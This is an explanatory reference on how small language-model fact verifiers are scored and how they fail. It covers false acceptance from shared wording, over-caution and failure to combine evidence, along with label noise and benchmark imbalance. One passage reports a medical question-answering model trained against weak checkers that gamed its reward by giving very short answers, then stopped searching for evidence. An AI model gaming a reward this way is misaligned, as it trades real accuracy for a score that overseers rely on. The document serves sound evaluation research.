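# How Small Fact Verifiers Go Wrong: Measuring False Acceptance from Shared Wording, Over-Caution and Failure to Combine Evidence

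## What a small fact verifier does

A small fact verifier is a language model that decides whether a document supports a claim. It has from a few hundred million to about eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the largest language models. Developers use verifiers mostly to check text that larger models have written. For example, a chatbot that answers questions from a company's files may add a detail that appears in none of them, an error called a hallucination. A verifier can catch the detail before a user reads it.

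A verifier makes a false acceptance when it outputs "supported" but the correct label is "not supported". A false rejection is the opposite error. Two verifiers can have the same overall score even if one makes mostly false acceptances and the other mostly false rejections, so anyone choosing between them needs to know how often each one makes both kinds of error.

### The task and its origin in entailment

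*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a verifier of the same name that later papers often use for comparison, defines the task as a function:

$$M(D, c) \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here *D* is the grounding document, *c* is the claim, and the output is 1 for "supported" and 0 for "not supported". Only the grounding document counts as evidence, so a claim that is true but absent from the document gets a 0. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of twelve checking methods on eleven datasets, applies the same rule, on the grounds that judging a fact against "the real world" depends on the judge's knowledge, values and beliefs.

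Fact verification comes from natural language inference, an older task in which a system receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. The label is entailment if a reader who accepts the premise must also accept the hypothesis, contradiction if that reader must reject it, and neutral if the premise does not settle the matter. In fact verification, the document is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis.

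Take an invented document of two sentences:

> A clinic in Lund gave forty asthma patients a new drug and forty others a placebo. Within a year, twelve patients in the drug group and twenty-five in the placebo group had a severe attack.

| Claim | Three-way label | Two-way label |
|---|---|---|
| Forty patients received a placebo. | entailment | supported |
| Nobody in the drug group had a severe attack. | contradiction | not supported |
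| The drug costs less than older asthma drugs. | neutral | not supported |

Most verifiers merge the last two rows into one label. *TRUE* gives the practical reason that a developer who filters a model's output wants to hold back both kinds of claim. Using two labels also lets *TRUE* put datasets with different labelling schemes on one scale. *MiniCheck* and *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026), which introduces a one-billion-parameter verifier, drop the contradiction class on the ground that outright contradictions are rare in the claims that verifiers usually check. The extra labels also seem to add little accuracy. When *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) trained one scorer on different subsets of the three label probabilities, its best version reached 74.4 on a 100-point scale from the entailment probability alone and 74.0 from all three. With two other underlying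 models, the extra labels added at most one point.

Merging contradicted and unmentioned claims under one label does lose information that some users need. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a language model's stored knowledge into encyclopedia articles and checks them, keeps three verdicts to separate errors from gaps in knowledge. A judge that counted claims the evidence doesn't mention as refuted would inflate the measured rate of false claims. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), models of seven and eight billion parameters also choose between "Support", "Contradict" and "Not Enough Evidence" for scientific claims. For their four-billion-parameter verifier in *HalluGuard* (2025), Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues generated equal numbers of contradicted and unmentioned claims for training, then labelled both "hallucinated". Two labels are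 enough when the only decision is whether to pass or block a claim.

### The closed-world rule

A sentence often makes several claims. *VeriTrail* (2025), a system for tracing unsupported statements, gives the example of a company that bought two startups in 2020 as part of an expansion into healthcare. The purchase and the reason for it are separate subclaims, and a document may support only the purchase.

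The usual standard for such cases is the closed-world rule, which accepts a claim if the evidence supports every subclaim and otherwise rejects it. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an open-world rule, which rejects a claim only when the evidence contradicts it. Suppose the claim is that the clinic in Lund gave forty patients a new drug free of charge. The document supports the claim that the clinic gave forty patients the drug but contains nothing about payment, so the closed-world rule rejects the claim and the open-world rule accepts it.

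The closed-world rule is strict because a single unsupported subclaim makes the whole sentence unsupported. The verifier also has to find the subclaims itself, because its input doesn't list them.

### Why the models are small

The main reason is the number of checks. FActScore, a 2023 method for grading biographies written by language models, splits each biography into single facts and checks each one against retrieved documents. According to *MiniCheck*, a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 such facts. At five documents per fact, that makes 130 to 205 checks for about a paragraph of text.

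*MiniCheck* also reports that checking a test set of about 13,000 claims cost $107 with GPT-4. The best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, cost $0.24 and came within a point of GPT-4's score. If each check cost the same in FActScore, verifying one biography would cost between $1.07 and $1.69 with GPT-4 and less than half a cent with MiniCheck. Those are 2024 prices, but a wide gap remains. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) found a 187-fold difference in cost per claim between a cheap commercial verifier and GPT-6 Astra. Small models can also run on a company's own machines, which matters to banks and other firms that cannot send documents to an outside provider.

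Verifiers can also score answers in reinforcement learning, which multiplies the number of checks again. A language model writes many answers, and training pushes it towards those that score well. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) bases its reward on the share of an answer's facts that the evidence supports, then adds terms for detail and relevance. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that without such terms, a model could raise its share by writing very little. Laban and colleagues point out that a verifier must reach a minimum speed to be used this way. Their scorers handled around 430 documents a minute, against 20 to 40 for methods that generate and answer questions about the text.

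A checker's errors do more damage when its verdicts are used as a training reward, because the language model adapts to them. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained a medical question-answering model with four different checkers. One checker labelled more than 97% of claims neutral, although the model inside it did well on ordinary entailment tests. Neutral claims added nothing to the reward, so the checker provided almost no training signal. Another, which ran on GPT-4o-mini with a prompt that discouraged neutral verdicts, led the model to give very short answers. When the researchers blocked that shortcut, the model stopped searching for evidence, and later it answered in languages other than English. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that several published rewards similarly credited length, format or brevity instead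 of factual accuracy.

### Three designs

**Sentence-by-sentence entailment scorers** compare one document sentence with one claim sentence at a time. Laban and colleagues arrived at this design after an entailment model, given a whole document and a three-sentence summary, gave a 0.91 probability of entailment even though nothing in the document supported the last sentence. Their scorer, SummaC, runs the entailment model on every pair of document and summary sentences, keeps the highest score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores. In their example, the three highest scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average to 0.67.

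Averaging conflicts with the closed-world rule, because if 0.5 were enough to pass, this summary would pass with a sentence that has almost no support. *TRUE* suggests taking the minimum instead, though this causes more false rejections. The design also does poorly when a claim combines facts from two sentences, because the model never receives both at once. SummaC's trained variant replaces the maximum with a small layer that uses the whole distribution of scores, but each score still comes from a single pair.

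**Document-level classifiers** read a longer stretch of text and return one score for the claim. AlignScore, a 2023 model with 355 million parameters, splits the document into chunks of about 350 words, scores the claim against each chunk and keeps the best score. MiniCheck's 770-million-parameter model uses chunks of about 500 words. Its developers trained it on 35,000 examples, compared with 4.7 million for AlignScore, and wrote many of them so that supporting a fact required two sentences together. These classifiers can combine neighbouring sentences, but they can't combine evidence from separate chunks when only the best chunk's score counts. They also give no explanation that a user could check when they disagree with the score.

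**Generators that write a rationale** produce a short passage of reasoning before the verdict. Rao and colleagues formalize this as a function that returns a reasoning trace along with the 0 or 1. ThinknCheck works this way, and HalluGuard also writes a justification that cites the relevant parts of the document. A person can check the rationale, but each verdict takes longer because the model writes more text. General-purpose models of up to eight billion parameters can do the same job when prompted, without special training.

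### How researchers score a verifier

Most verifiers first produce a score, such as a probability, and then label the claim "supported" if the score is above a threshold. *MiniCheck* sets the threshold at the midpoint of the score's range, usually 0.5, while Laban and colleagues tune it separately for each dataset.

Every verdict then falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are supported claims that the verifier accepts, and false negatives (FN) are supported claims that it rejects. True negatives (TN) are unsupported claims that it rejects, and false positives (FP) are unsupported claims that it accepts. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected:

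$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Papers usually multiply the result by 100. Plain accuracy would mislead because test sets are lopsided. In the six datasets that Laban and colleagues collected, the proportion of consistent summaries runs from under 7% to over 90%. A program that always answered "supported" would be right about nine times in ten on the dataset with the most consistent summaries, but its balanced accuracy would be 50. Real models can score this low. Bergeron and colleagues list Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a general model not adapted to the task, at 50.3 on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pools human-labelled claims from several sources.

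The threshold can change the score substantially. On the same benchmark, *MiniCheck* reports 62.1 for the trained variant of SummaC at the midpoint threshold and 71.3 after tuning the threshold for each dataset. MiniCheck's own score rises only from 74.7 to 75.1. The averaging method also matters, as the verifier from Do Rosario and Atef scored 73.3 when they averaged over eleven datasets and 79.3 when they pooled all the claims.

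Some papers report macro F1, among them *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026), which tests MiniCheck and other hallucination detectors. F1 combines two quantities for one label: how often the verifier is right when it assigns the label, and how many of the claims that deserve the label receive it. Macro F1 is the plain average over both labels:

$$\text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN} + \frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

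Macro F1 and balanced accuracy aren't directly comparable because macro F1 also depends on the mix of supported and unsupported claims in the test set. A verifier that accepts 80% of supported claims and rejects 80% of unsupported ones has a balanced accuracy of 80 on any mix. Its macro F1 is also 80 when half the claims are supported, but drops to about 66 when 90% are.

Neither number shows whether a verifier tends to accept unsupported claims or reject supported ones. A model that accepts 95% of supported claims and rejects 65% of unsupported ones has a balanced accuracy of 80, and so does a model that accepts 65% and rejects 95%. On 495 claims, Do Rosario and Atef measured a balanced accuracy of 73.3 for the cheap verifier and 73.8 for GPT-6 Astra, a difference well within the noise, but the cheap verifier accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra accepted 28.

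### Three failures on one document

Errors in the same direction can have different causes. Rao and colleagues sorted ThinknCheck's mistakes by type, and the following sections cover three of those types. The document about the clinic in Lund can illustrate all three.

**False acceptance from shared wording.** The correct label for the claim "Twenty-five patients in the drug group had a severe attack" is "not supported", because the document gives that number for the placebo group. But every word and every pair of neighbouring words in the claim appears in the document, so lexical overlap, the share of a claim's words or word pairs that also occur in the document, is 100%. A verifier that relies on overlap wrongly accepts the claim.

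**Over-cautiousness.** The claim "The new drug did not prevent every severe attack" follows from the second sentence alone, which reports that twelve patients in the drug group had a severe attack. An over-cautious verifier rejects the claim because no sentence states outright what the drug did or did not prevent.

**Aggregation failure** is a failure to combine evidence from different sentences. The claim "Asthma patients at a clinic in Lund had severe attacks" depends on two sentences, the first for the illness and the place and the second for the attacks. A verifier that cannot combine them rejects a supported claim, and its verdict alone doesn't distinguish this error from over-caution. Aggregation failure can also cause a false acceptance. To reject the claim that most patients on the drug had a severe attack, a verifier must compare the twelve in the second sentence with the forty in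 the first.

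## Preparing a test set whose errors can be trusted

A verifier's verdict can differ from the label in a test set because a search tool supplied the wrong document or because someone mislabelled the claim. The test set may also contain too few claims of some kind to reveal a weakness. Anyone counting errors should therefore first hold the evidence fixed, check the labels, find out what reasoning the claims require, and record how many claims carry each label.

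### What LLM-AggreFact contains

Many tests of small verifiers start from LLM-AggreFact, a pooled benchmark that *MiniCheck* introduced with ten datasets. The test portions of these datasets differ a great deal.

| Dataset | Where the claims come from | Test claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | news summaries, 58 words on average | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | news summaries, 25 words on average | 558 | 49% |
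| TofuEval-MediaSum | summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | summaries of city council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences and the pages they cite | 358 | 69% |
| Reveal | reasoning steps in models' answers | 1,710 | 77% |
| ClaimVerify | answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | single facts taken from models' answers | 1,566 | 76% |
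| ExpertQA | answers to questions written by experts | 3,702 | 20% |
| LFQA | long answers to everyday questions | 1,911 | 41% |

AggreFact, TofuEval and ClaimVerify already used two labels. For the other datasets, the developers counted full support as "supported" and everything else as "not supported". A Wikipedia sentence that its source supports only in part is therefore labelled "not supported", as the closed-world rule requires. The same label covers claims unrelated to their document.

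The benchmark has grown since 2024. The ten original datasets hold about 28,000 claims across their development and test sets. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* lists an eleventh, RAGTruth, which contains answers that models wrote from retrieved documents. On Hugging Face, lytang's *MiniCheck & LLM-AggreFact* gives the current size as 59,700 claims. If RAGTruth accounts for the whole increase, it makes up a little over half of the benchmark, and a score pooled over all claims is largely a score on RAGTruth. Averaging over datasets instead gives small ones too much weight, since the 358 claims in WiCE count as much as the 3,702 in ExpertQA.

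### Fix the evidence

A label is only valid for the document that the annotator read. LLM-AggreFact excludes the biographies from FActScore because the annotators could search for articles other than the ones a model retrieves, so a noticeable share of the labels look wrong to anyone who has only the retrieved article. Storing each claim with the one document behind its label, and giving that document to every verifier under test, keeps the evidence the same.

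Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, measured how much a search tool can distort the result. They tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, a general model, on four datasets. AVeriTeC has real-world claims and web pages, SciFact has expert-written claims and biomedical abstracts, ClimateCheck has social-media posts and scientific abstracts, and ClimateFEVER has climate claims and Wikipedia pages. One comparison was between giving the models no evidence and giving them passages found by keyword search. The other was between those search results and gold evidence (the passages that annotators had linked to the claim). The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows.

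| Dataset | Search results instead of no evidence, 8B | Same, 70B | Gold evidence instead of search results, 8B | Same, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | +21.6 | +6.8 | +16 | +14 |
| SciFact | +0.3 | +0.3 | +19 | +18 |
| ClimateCheck | −24.4 | −19.4 | +14 | +15 |
| ClimateFEVER | +3.9 | +20.1 | +20 | +22 |

Gold evidence added 14 to 22 points in every case. On ClimateCheck, adding search results lowered the smaller model's score from 52.6% with the claim alone to 28.2%, which is below the 34.9% for random guessing. The search had found only about 6% of the relevant abstracts in its first five results. A tester who looked only at the 28.2% would wrongly blame the model for the poor search results.

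A verifier can still make mistakes when it has the gold evidence, however. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used a nine-billion-parameter model to check 293 claims from AVeriTeC and from two datasets of claims about Wikipedia, FEVER and FEVER 2.0. At first the system searched only small stores of passages that the annotations pointed to, and a single search delivered the complete annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. Of these, 62 had annotated evidence, and in 56 cases the model had received all of it. Those 56 errors arose in judgement or later processing, so better retrieval would not have prevented them.

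The researchers then let the system search the full collections, which for Wikipedia meant 20.8 million passages. Accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. The AVeriTeC drop reflects both a larger search and a different kind of text, because the full collection holds raw web pages while the small stores held the annotators' own questions and answers. On the Wikipedia claims, the system got 101 of the 128 claims with annotated evidence right in both settings. Nearly all the loss came from the 65 claims labelled "not enough information", where correct verdicts fell from 49 to 14.

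For 39 of those 65 claims, the small stores contained nothing on the subject, so rejecting the claim was easy. The full collection supplied pages on the right subject that did not settle the claim, and the model usually answered "supported" or "refuted" anyway. A test set should therefore pair unsupported claims with documents on the same subject, or it will make a verifier look safer than it is. LLM-AggreFact contains some easy pairs with off-topic documents. For LFQA, models wrote some of the answers from randomly chosen documents, and FactCheck-GPT has a separate "irrelevant" label that the benchmark merges into "not supported".

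Three smaller points from Pavlíček and colleagues also affect what counts as an error:

- **Rules applied after the verdict.** Their system changed a verdict to "not enough information" when the model's reply failed certain checks. On AVeriTeC, the checks lowered the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. One of them treated the word "states", in a claim about revenue going to states in Nigeria, as a verb of speech, and sent the claim to a review of who had said what. A tester should keep the model's raw verdict as well as the final one.
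- **The label scheme.** On AVeriTeC the system answered "not enough information" for 19 claims that the evidence refuted. These errors disappear in a test with only two labels.
- **Repeated runs.** The researchers ran the same condition twice with random sampling switched off. The model received identical input for all 293 claims and changed its verdict on 20. Accuracy moved by only one claim per dataset because the changes nearly cancelled out. A single run is thus enough for a rough overall score, but a list of individual errors should leave out claims on which the verdict flips.

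All 293 claims were used to develop the system, so the absolute scores may not carry over to new claims. The model is also slightly larger than the verifiers this reference covers.

### Check the labels

People make mistakes when they label claims, and sometimes they reasonably disagree. Three of *MiniCheck*'s developers separately labelled 80 of its synthetic training examples and then settled their differences. On average, one person's first answer matched the agreed label 85% of the time for one type of example and 88% for the other. Having three people carefully label every claim is impractical for most test sets.

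In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) used language models in a three-stage review to select labels for people to recheck. They drew 1,749 claims, half supported and half unsupported, from 14 datasets: the eleven in LLM-AggreFact, plus SciFact, HoVer (claims that need facts from several Wikipedia pages) and CoverBench (claims about complex material such as financial tables).

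1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every claim and wrote out their reasoning. The researchers kept the 40% of claims on which at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. GPT-4o-mini graded that reasoning under three separate prompts, each acting as a judge of one quality. The prompts asked whether the reasoning covered every part of the claim, whether it led to the stated verdict, and whether each step was sound. A claim stayed in only if all three judges approved, which left 344.
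3. Two of five authors read each remaining claim with the model's reasoning and answered two questions: is the reasoning correct, and is any point debatable?

For 117 claims, both readers found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, so the original label was wrong. For 68, both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable, so the model had made a real error. The other 159 were ambiguous. So when a model contradicted a label and gave convincing reasons, the model was clearly at fault only about one time in five.

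Over the whole set, 6.7% of the labels were wrong and 9.1% of the claims were ambiguous. Scored against the original labels, a flawless verifier would have appeared to make 117 errors, before counting the ambiguous claims. At about four minutes a claim, one person would need around 23 hours to read the 344 claims this method requires, compared with 117 hours for all 1,749.

The researchers put the ambiguous claims in a set called GrayFacts and the rest, with corrected labels, in one called ClearFacts. They sorted the ambiguous claims by the main cause of the ambiguity.

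| Kind of ambiguity | Share of GrayFacts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the document is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | The document is about a photographer called Richardson, and the claim is about Terry Richardson. |
| Linguistic: the wording allows several readings | 29.6% | A company explains that an offensive tweet was a joke. The claim is that it apologized. |
| Knowledge: the reader needs outside facts | 20.1% | A table of a language's sounds includes the phonetic symbol ɲ. The claim is that the language has the Spanish ñ. |
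| Numerical: the answer depends on rounding | 10.1% | The document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds. The claim is "around 198 pounds". |

The remaining 2.5% fit none of these. Few readers would dispute the last example, which suggests that the category is broad. A claim was labelled ambiguous whenever one reader saw something debatable in it, so some claims in GrayFacts probably do have a clear answer.

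Cleaning the labels changed which verifier looked best. The researchers compared nine models by macro F1, without showing them worked examples. MiniCheck 7B, a later and larger version of the 770-million-parameter verifier, dropped from second place to fifth.

| Model | Macro F1, original labels | Rank | Macro F1, ClearFacts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
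| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained on reasoning | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on reasoning | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

The other four models kept their ranks. Only half a point separates fourth place from fifth, so the sizes of the gains are more informative than the ranks. Every model scored higher on ClearFacts, but MiniCheck gained 7.8 points, while the three models that overtook it gained about 12 each. MiniCheck had matched the original labels on the ambiguous claims more often than any other model, with a macro F1 of 30.9 against 9.4 for o1. It lost that advantage when the researchers removed those claims.

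Seo and colleagues suspect that scores on GrayFacts are so low because the source datasets label ambiguous cases by different conventions. The selection alone would also produce low scores, because a claim could enter GrayFacts only if a strong model had contradicted its label, and similar models will tend to contradict it too. The ranking excludes the four models used to flag claims, which removes the most direct bias. But o1 comes from the same company as two of them, and the three Llama models in the ranking are closely related to the one used for flagging.

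The corrections were also lopsided, turning a set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims into one with 897 supported and 693 unsupported. In AggreFact-CNN, the number of unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21, so the review relabelled or removed at least 26 of the 47. If an annotator wrongly marked a supported claim "not supported", a verifier's correct acceptance of it counts as a false acceptance. But part of the imbalance may come from the review procedure. The models tended to accept ambiguous claims, so they mostly challenged "not supported" labels, and the human readers saw a model's argument before they decided.

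The two readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the claims, and the authors rechecked disputed cases to rule out slips. Nobody reread the 1,405 claims that the models had not flagged, so any wrong label that all four models agreed with remains. The authors warn against applying the 16% total to the full datasets.

Their warning rests partly on a filter that ran before the review. Llama 3.1 405B read each claim without its document and discarded those it classed as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept", which doesn't identify the employees or the offer. This removed about 42% of the claims. A second filter removed another 3% that nearly copied the document. In samples of 100 claims from each dataset, the first filter kept 94 from Reveal but only 15 from RAGTruth.

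Many of the discarded claims were probably usable. In *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 rewrote claims from seven datasets so that each made sense alone, changing between 11% and 57% of the claims in each dataset. This did not help, as GPT-4's balanced accuracy as a verifier stayed at 75.3 and the best MiniCheck model's fell from 74.7 to 74.1. The document usually makes it clear who "he" or "the band" is. Chatbot answers are full of sentences with such references, so a test set without them is cleaner than the text the verifier will check in use.

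A tester can use this method but should correct for its main bias, which is that rereading only the claims where a verifier disagrees with the label can raise that verifier's score but hardly ever lower it. A random sample of the claims where the verifier and the label agree should be reread too, and the readers should decide before they see any model's reasoning. Some noise will remain even then. Usmanova and colleagues had two annotators relabel a sample of errors, found only moderate agreement, and chose to treat any gap between systems of less than about five points as noise.

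### Find out what reasoning the claims demand

A verifier cannot show that it fails to combine evidence if every claim in the test repeats a single sentence of its document. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, examined what the claims in LLM-AggreFact require. GPT-4o-mini judged 30,400 claims from the development portion and wrote out its reasoning for each. The researchers kept the 24,100 cases where its verdict matched the label and read 1,000 of them closely, drawn from all the source datasets. They found six patterns:

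- **Direct matching.** The model finds a passage that states or paraphrases the claim, or contradicts it.
- **Nuance and implication.** The document supports the claim without stating it. A reviewer's praise for shrimp "you could really sink your teeth into" supports a claim that reviewers liked the fresh ingredients.
- **Absence of evidence.** The document covers the topic but lacks the fact. One document explains how to work out a star's temperature from its spectrum and contains nothing about the claim that mass and energy determine it.
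- **Synthesis.** Several passages support the claim together, as when a few separate complaints show that customers find a restaurant's food poor.
- **Mismatched scope.** The claim is broader or narrower than the document, or adds something to it. A passage on the conservation of energy supports only a third of a claim that also covers mass and chemical equilibrium.
- **Step-by-step checking.** The model goes through a sequence, such as the instructions in a recipe.

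Direct matching is by far the most common of the six patterns, with 27,988 instances. Step-by-step checking is rare, occurring in about 0.9% of cases even in RAGTruth, where it is most frequent. The list has no category for calculation, so a tester who cares about arithmetic will have to add claims that require it.

About half the claims in AggreFact-CNN involve synthesis, while datasets with a lot of direct matching tend to have little synthesis. Nuance and mismatched scope are more common in FactCheck-GPT and WiCE. Absence of evidence appears in under 1% of AggreFact-CNN cases and more than 70% of FactCheck-GPT cases. This difference partly reflects the labels, because a supported claim can hardly involve absence of evidence, and only about one in ten AggreFact-CNN claims is unsupported, compared with about four in five in FactCheck-GPT. The synthesis figure may also reflect claim length.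 AggreFact-CNN has by far the longest claims, and a summary of several sentences can draw on several passages without any one fact depending on two of them.

The main count of 27,988 exceeds the number of cases, 24,100, so some cases must contain more than one instance of a pattern. The count therefore cannot be converted into a percentage of claims. If RAGTruth supplies about half of the development claims, as the benchmark's growth suggests, the total also reflects that dataset more than any other.

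The sample also leaves out the cases that GPT-4o-mini got wrong, about 21% of the total, which are probably the hardest. Some of these will be mislabelled, but others will need more than matching, so synthesis could be more common than the analysis suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that another model might have produced different reasoning and that sorting it into patterns takes subjective judgement. A written explanation also shows only one way to reach a verdict, and a small verifier might reach the same verdict on a "synthesis" claim from shared words alone.

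For a new test set, the practical step is to tag each claim with the patterns it needs and count the claims under each tag. The count determines how precisely anyone can measure a failure. If a verifier's true error rate on some kind of claim is *p* and the test has *n* such claims, the measured rate has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and will usually fall within two standard errors of the truth. Suppose that 25 claims in a test of 500 need synthesis and that the verifier gets 20% of such claims wrong. The standard error is 8 points, so the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 36%. With 400 such claims the range narrows to between 16% and 24%.

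Some claims can be labelled correctly from their wording alone. Hiding the document tests for this. On ClimateCheck, Usmanova and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on only the claims, and it was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 39.7% for the winner of a 2025 fact-checking competition, which searched for evidence. Across the four datasets, classifiers that saw only the claim beat random guessing by 6.5 points of macro F1 (SciFact) to 26.7 points (ClimateCheck). A verifier trained on such data can learn the same shortcut. If it scores well above chance without documents, its errors with documents are weak evidence of how it uses them.

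### Record the balance of labels

The share of unsupported claims determines which kind of error looks more common. Take a verifier that wrongly accepts 20% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of supported ones. Per 1,000 claims with the label mix of two LLM-AggreFact datasets, it would make these errors:

| Label mix | Unsupported claims | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
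| AggreFact-CNN | 100 | 20 | 90 |
| Reveal | 770 | 154 | 23 |

Raw error counts can make a verifier look over-cautious on news summaries and careless on reasoning steps, even when its error rates for each label are the same on both, because the mix of labels differs. Each kind of error should therefore be reported as a rate among claims with the relevant label, along with the number of those claims.

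Balanced accuracy corrects for the mix of labels but becomes unstable when one label is rare. AggreFact-CNN has about 56 unsupported claims and about 500 supported ones in its test portion. Changing one verdict moves balanced accuracy by 0.9 points if the claim is unsupported and by 0.1 if it is supported. Unsupported claims also had the least reliable labels when Seo's team reread its sample, so a handful of wrong labels can shift a verifier's score on this dataset by several points.

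Plain accuracy can mislead even more. On the AVeriTeC claims that Pavlíček and colleagues used, their system had an accuracy of 65.0%, just below the 66% that a program would get by always answering "refuted". Balanced accuracy over the four labels was 57.6% for the system and would be 25% for the program.

The balance of supported to unsupported claims should be recorded last, because filtering out vague claims, adding documents on the right subject or adding more claims that need synthesis can each change it. ClearFacts started at one to one and ended with 56% of its claims supported.

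## Sorting errors by direction and type

Once the evidence is fixed and the labels are checked, a tester can sort the remaining errors. The tester sorts by direction first because it follows from the label and the verdict and takes no judgement. An error's type describes how the verifier went wrong, and someone has to read the claim and the document to assign it.

### Direction

Suppose that two verifiers both have a balanced accuracy of 78. Verifier A accepts 95% of supported claims and rejects 61% of unsupported ones, and verifier B does the reverse. On 800 supported and 200 unsupported claims, they would produce these results:

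| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| False rejections, out of 800 supported claims | 40 | 312 |
| False acceptances, out of 200 unsupported claims | 78 | 10 |
| All errors | 118 | 322 |
| Unsupported claims among those accepted | 78 of 838 (9%) | 10 of 498 (2%) |
| Supported claims among those rejected | 40 of 162 (25%) | 312 of 502 (62%) |

B makes almost three times as many errors as A, but with 200 supported and 800 unsupported claims the totals would swap. The better choice also depends on how harmful each type of error is. If a false acceptance does *c* times as much harm as a false rejection, the total harm on the original mix is 40 + 78*c* for A and 312 + 10*c* for B. These are equal when *c* is 4, so a developer who considers false acceptances more than four times as harmful should choose B. However, most of the claims B rejects in that mix are supported.

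Published error counts also depend on the mix of right and wrong answers in the test. *SLMJury* (2026) tests small models as judges of whether an answer to a problem is correct. For the three best judges, which have from 8 to about 14 billion parameters, 60–65% of the errors were acceptances of wrong answers. This share alone doesn't show that the judges lean towards acceptance. If 65% of the answers were wrong, a judge equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers would also make about 65% of its errors by accepting wrong ones.

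A test set in which every claim has the same label can show errors in only one direction. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of 500 claims taken from scientific papers, all labelled "supported". Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with seven billion parameters, answered "supported" for 85.2% of them, compared with 83.1% for the larger GPT-5-mini. On 800 claims from peer reviews, with four possible labels and the whole paper as evidence, GPT-5-mini got 37.9% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 17.0%. The small model's readiness to accept claims had helped it on the first set because every claim there was supported.

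The balance between a verifier's false acceptances and false rejections can also change without any change to the model. Raising the acceptance threshold turns some false acceptances into correct rejections and some correct acceptances into false rejections. Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Seo and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on their ambiguous claims with two prompts. One required only that the document strongly imply the claim, and the model accepted between 86% and 91% of the claims in each of the four main kinds of ambiguity. The other told the model to reject a claim if any of its information was missing from the document, and included nine worked examples. Acceptance fell to between 44% and 67%. Because the prompts differed in both wording and examples, it is unclear which mattered more. Testers should therefore report the prompt and threshold along with the error counts.

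### Types that describe the verifier's mistake

Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the errors of a one-billion-parameter verifier that writes a rationale before its verdict. They defined five types, plus a sixth for mathematical claims. The last column shows which directions of error each definition allows.

| Type | What the verifier does | Possible direction |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap bias | accepts a claim because its wording resembles the document's | false acceptance |
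| Insufficient aggregation | fails to combine information from several sentences | either |
| Negation or temporal confusion | mishandles a negation or a relation in time | either |
| Over-cautiousness | demands explicit evidence for every part of a claim and rejects the claim without it | false rejection |
| Hallucinated justification | writes confident reasoning that the document does not support | either |
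| Arithmetic reasoning | understands the problem but computes the wrong result | either |

These types classify errors in different ways. Lexical overlap bias and over-cautiousness are defined by both a direction and a supposed cause. Aggregation, negation and arithmetic errors are defined by the step that failed, and can go in either direction. Hallucinated justification is a fault in the rationale, so it can accompany any of the others, and a tester can't observe it in a verifier that outputs only a score.

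One error can fit several types. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, the verifier rejected the claim that a woman named Janet makes $18 a day at a farmers' market, although the document contained the numbers needed to calculate this. They classified the error as arithmetic. Another coder could classify it as over-caution, because the document never states the total, or as an aggregation error if the numbers are in different sentences.

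In the other example, the document gives the boiling point of water as 212°F and the claim gives it as 100°C. MiniCheck 7B rejected the claim. That could be an arithmetic failure or over-cautiousness, though a strict reader might defend the rejection because the conversion formula is outside knowledge. The one-billion-parameter verifier correctly accepted the claim, but its rationale included the false statement that 100°C equals 100°F. A tester who reviews only wrong verdicts would miss this error.

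The definition of over-caution is too broad because it includes rejecting a claim "even when most sub-claims are supported". Under the closed-world rule, that rejection is correct if even one subclaim lacks support. The type should apply only when the document supports every subclaim and the verifier objects that some part is not explicit. Otherwise, coders will record a wrong label as over-caution by the verifier.

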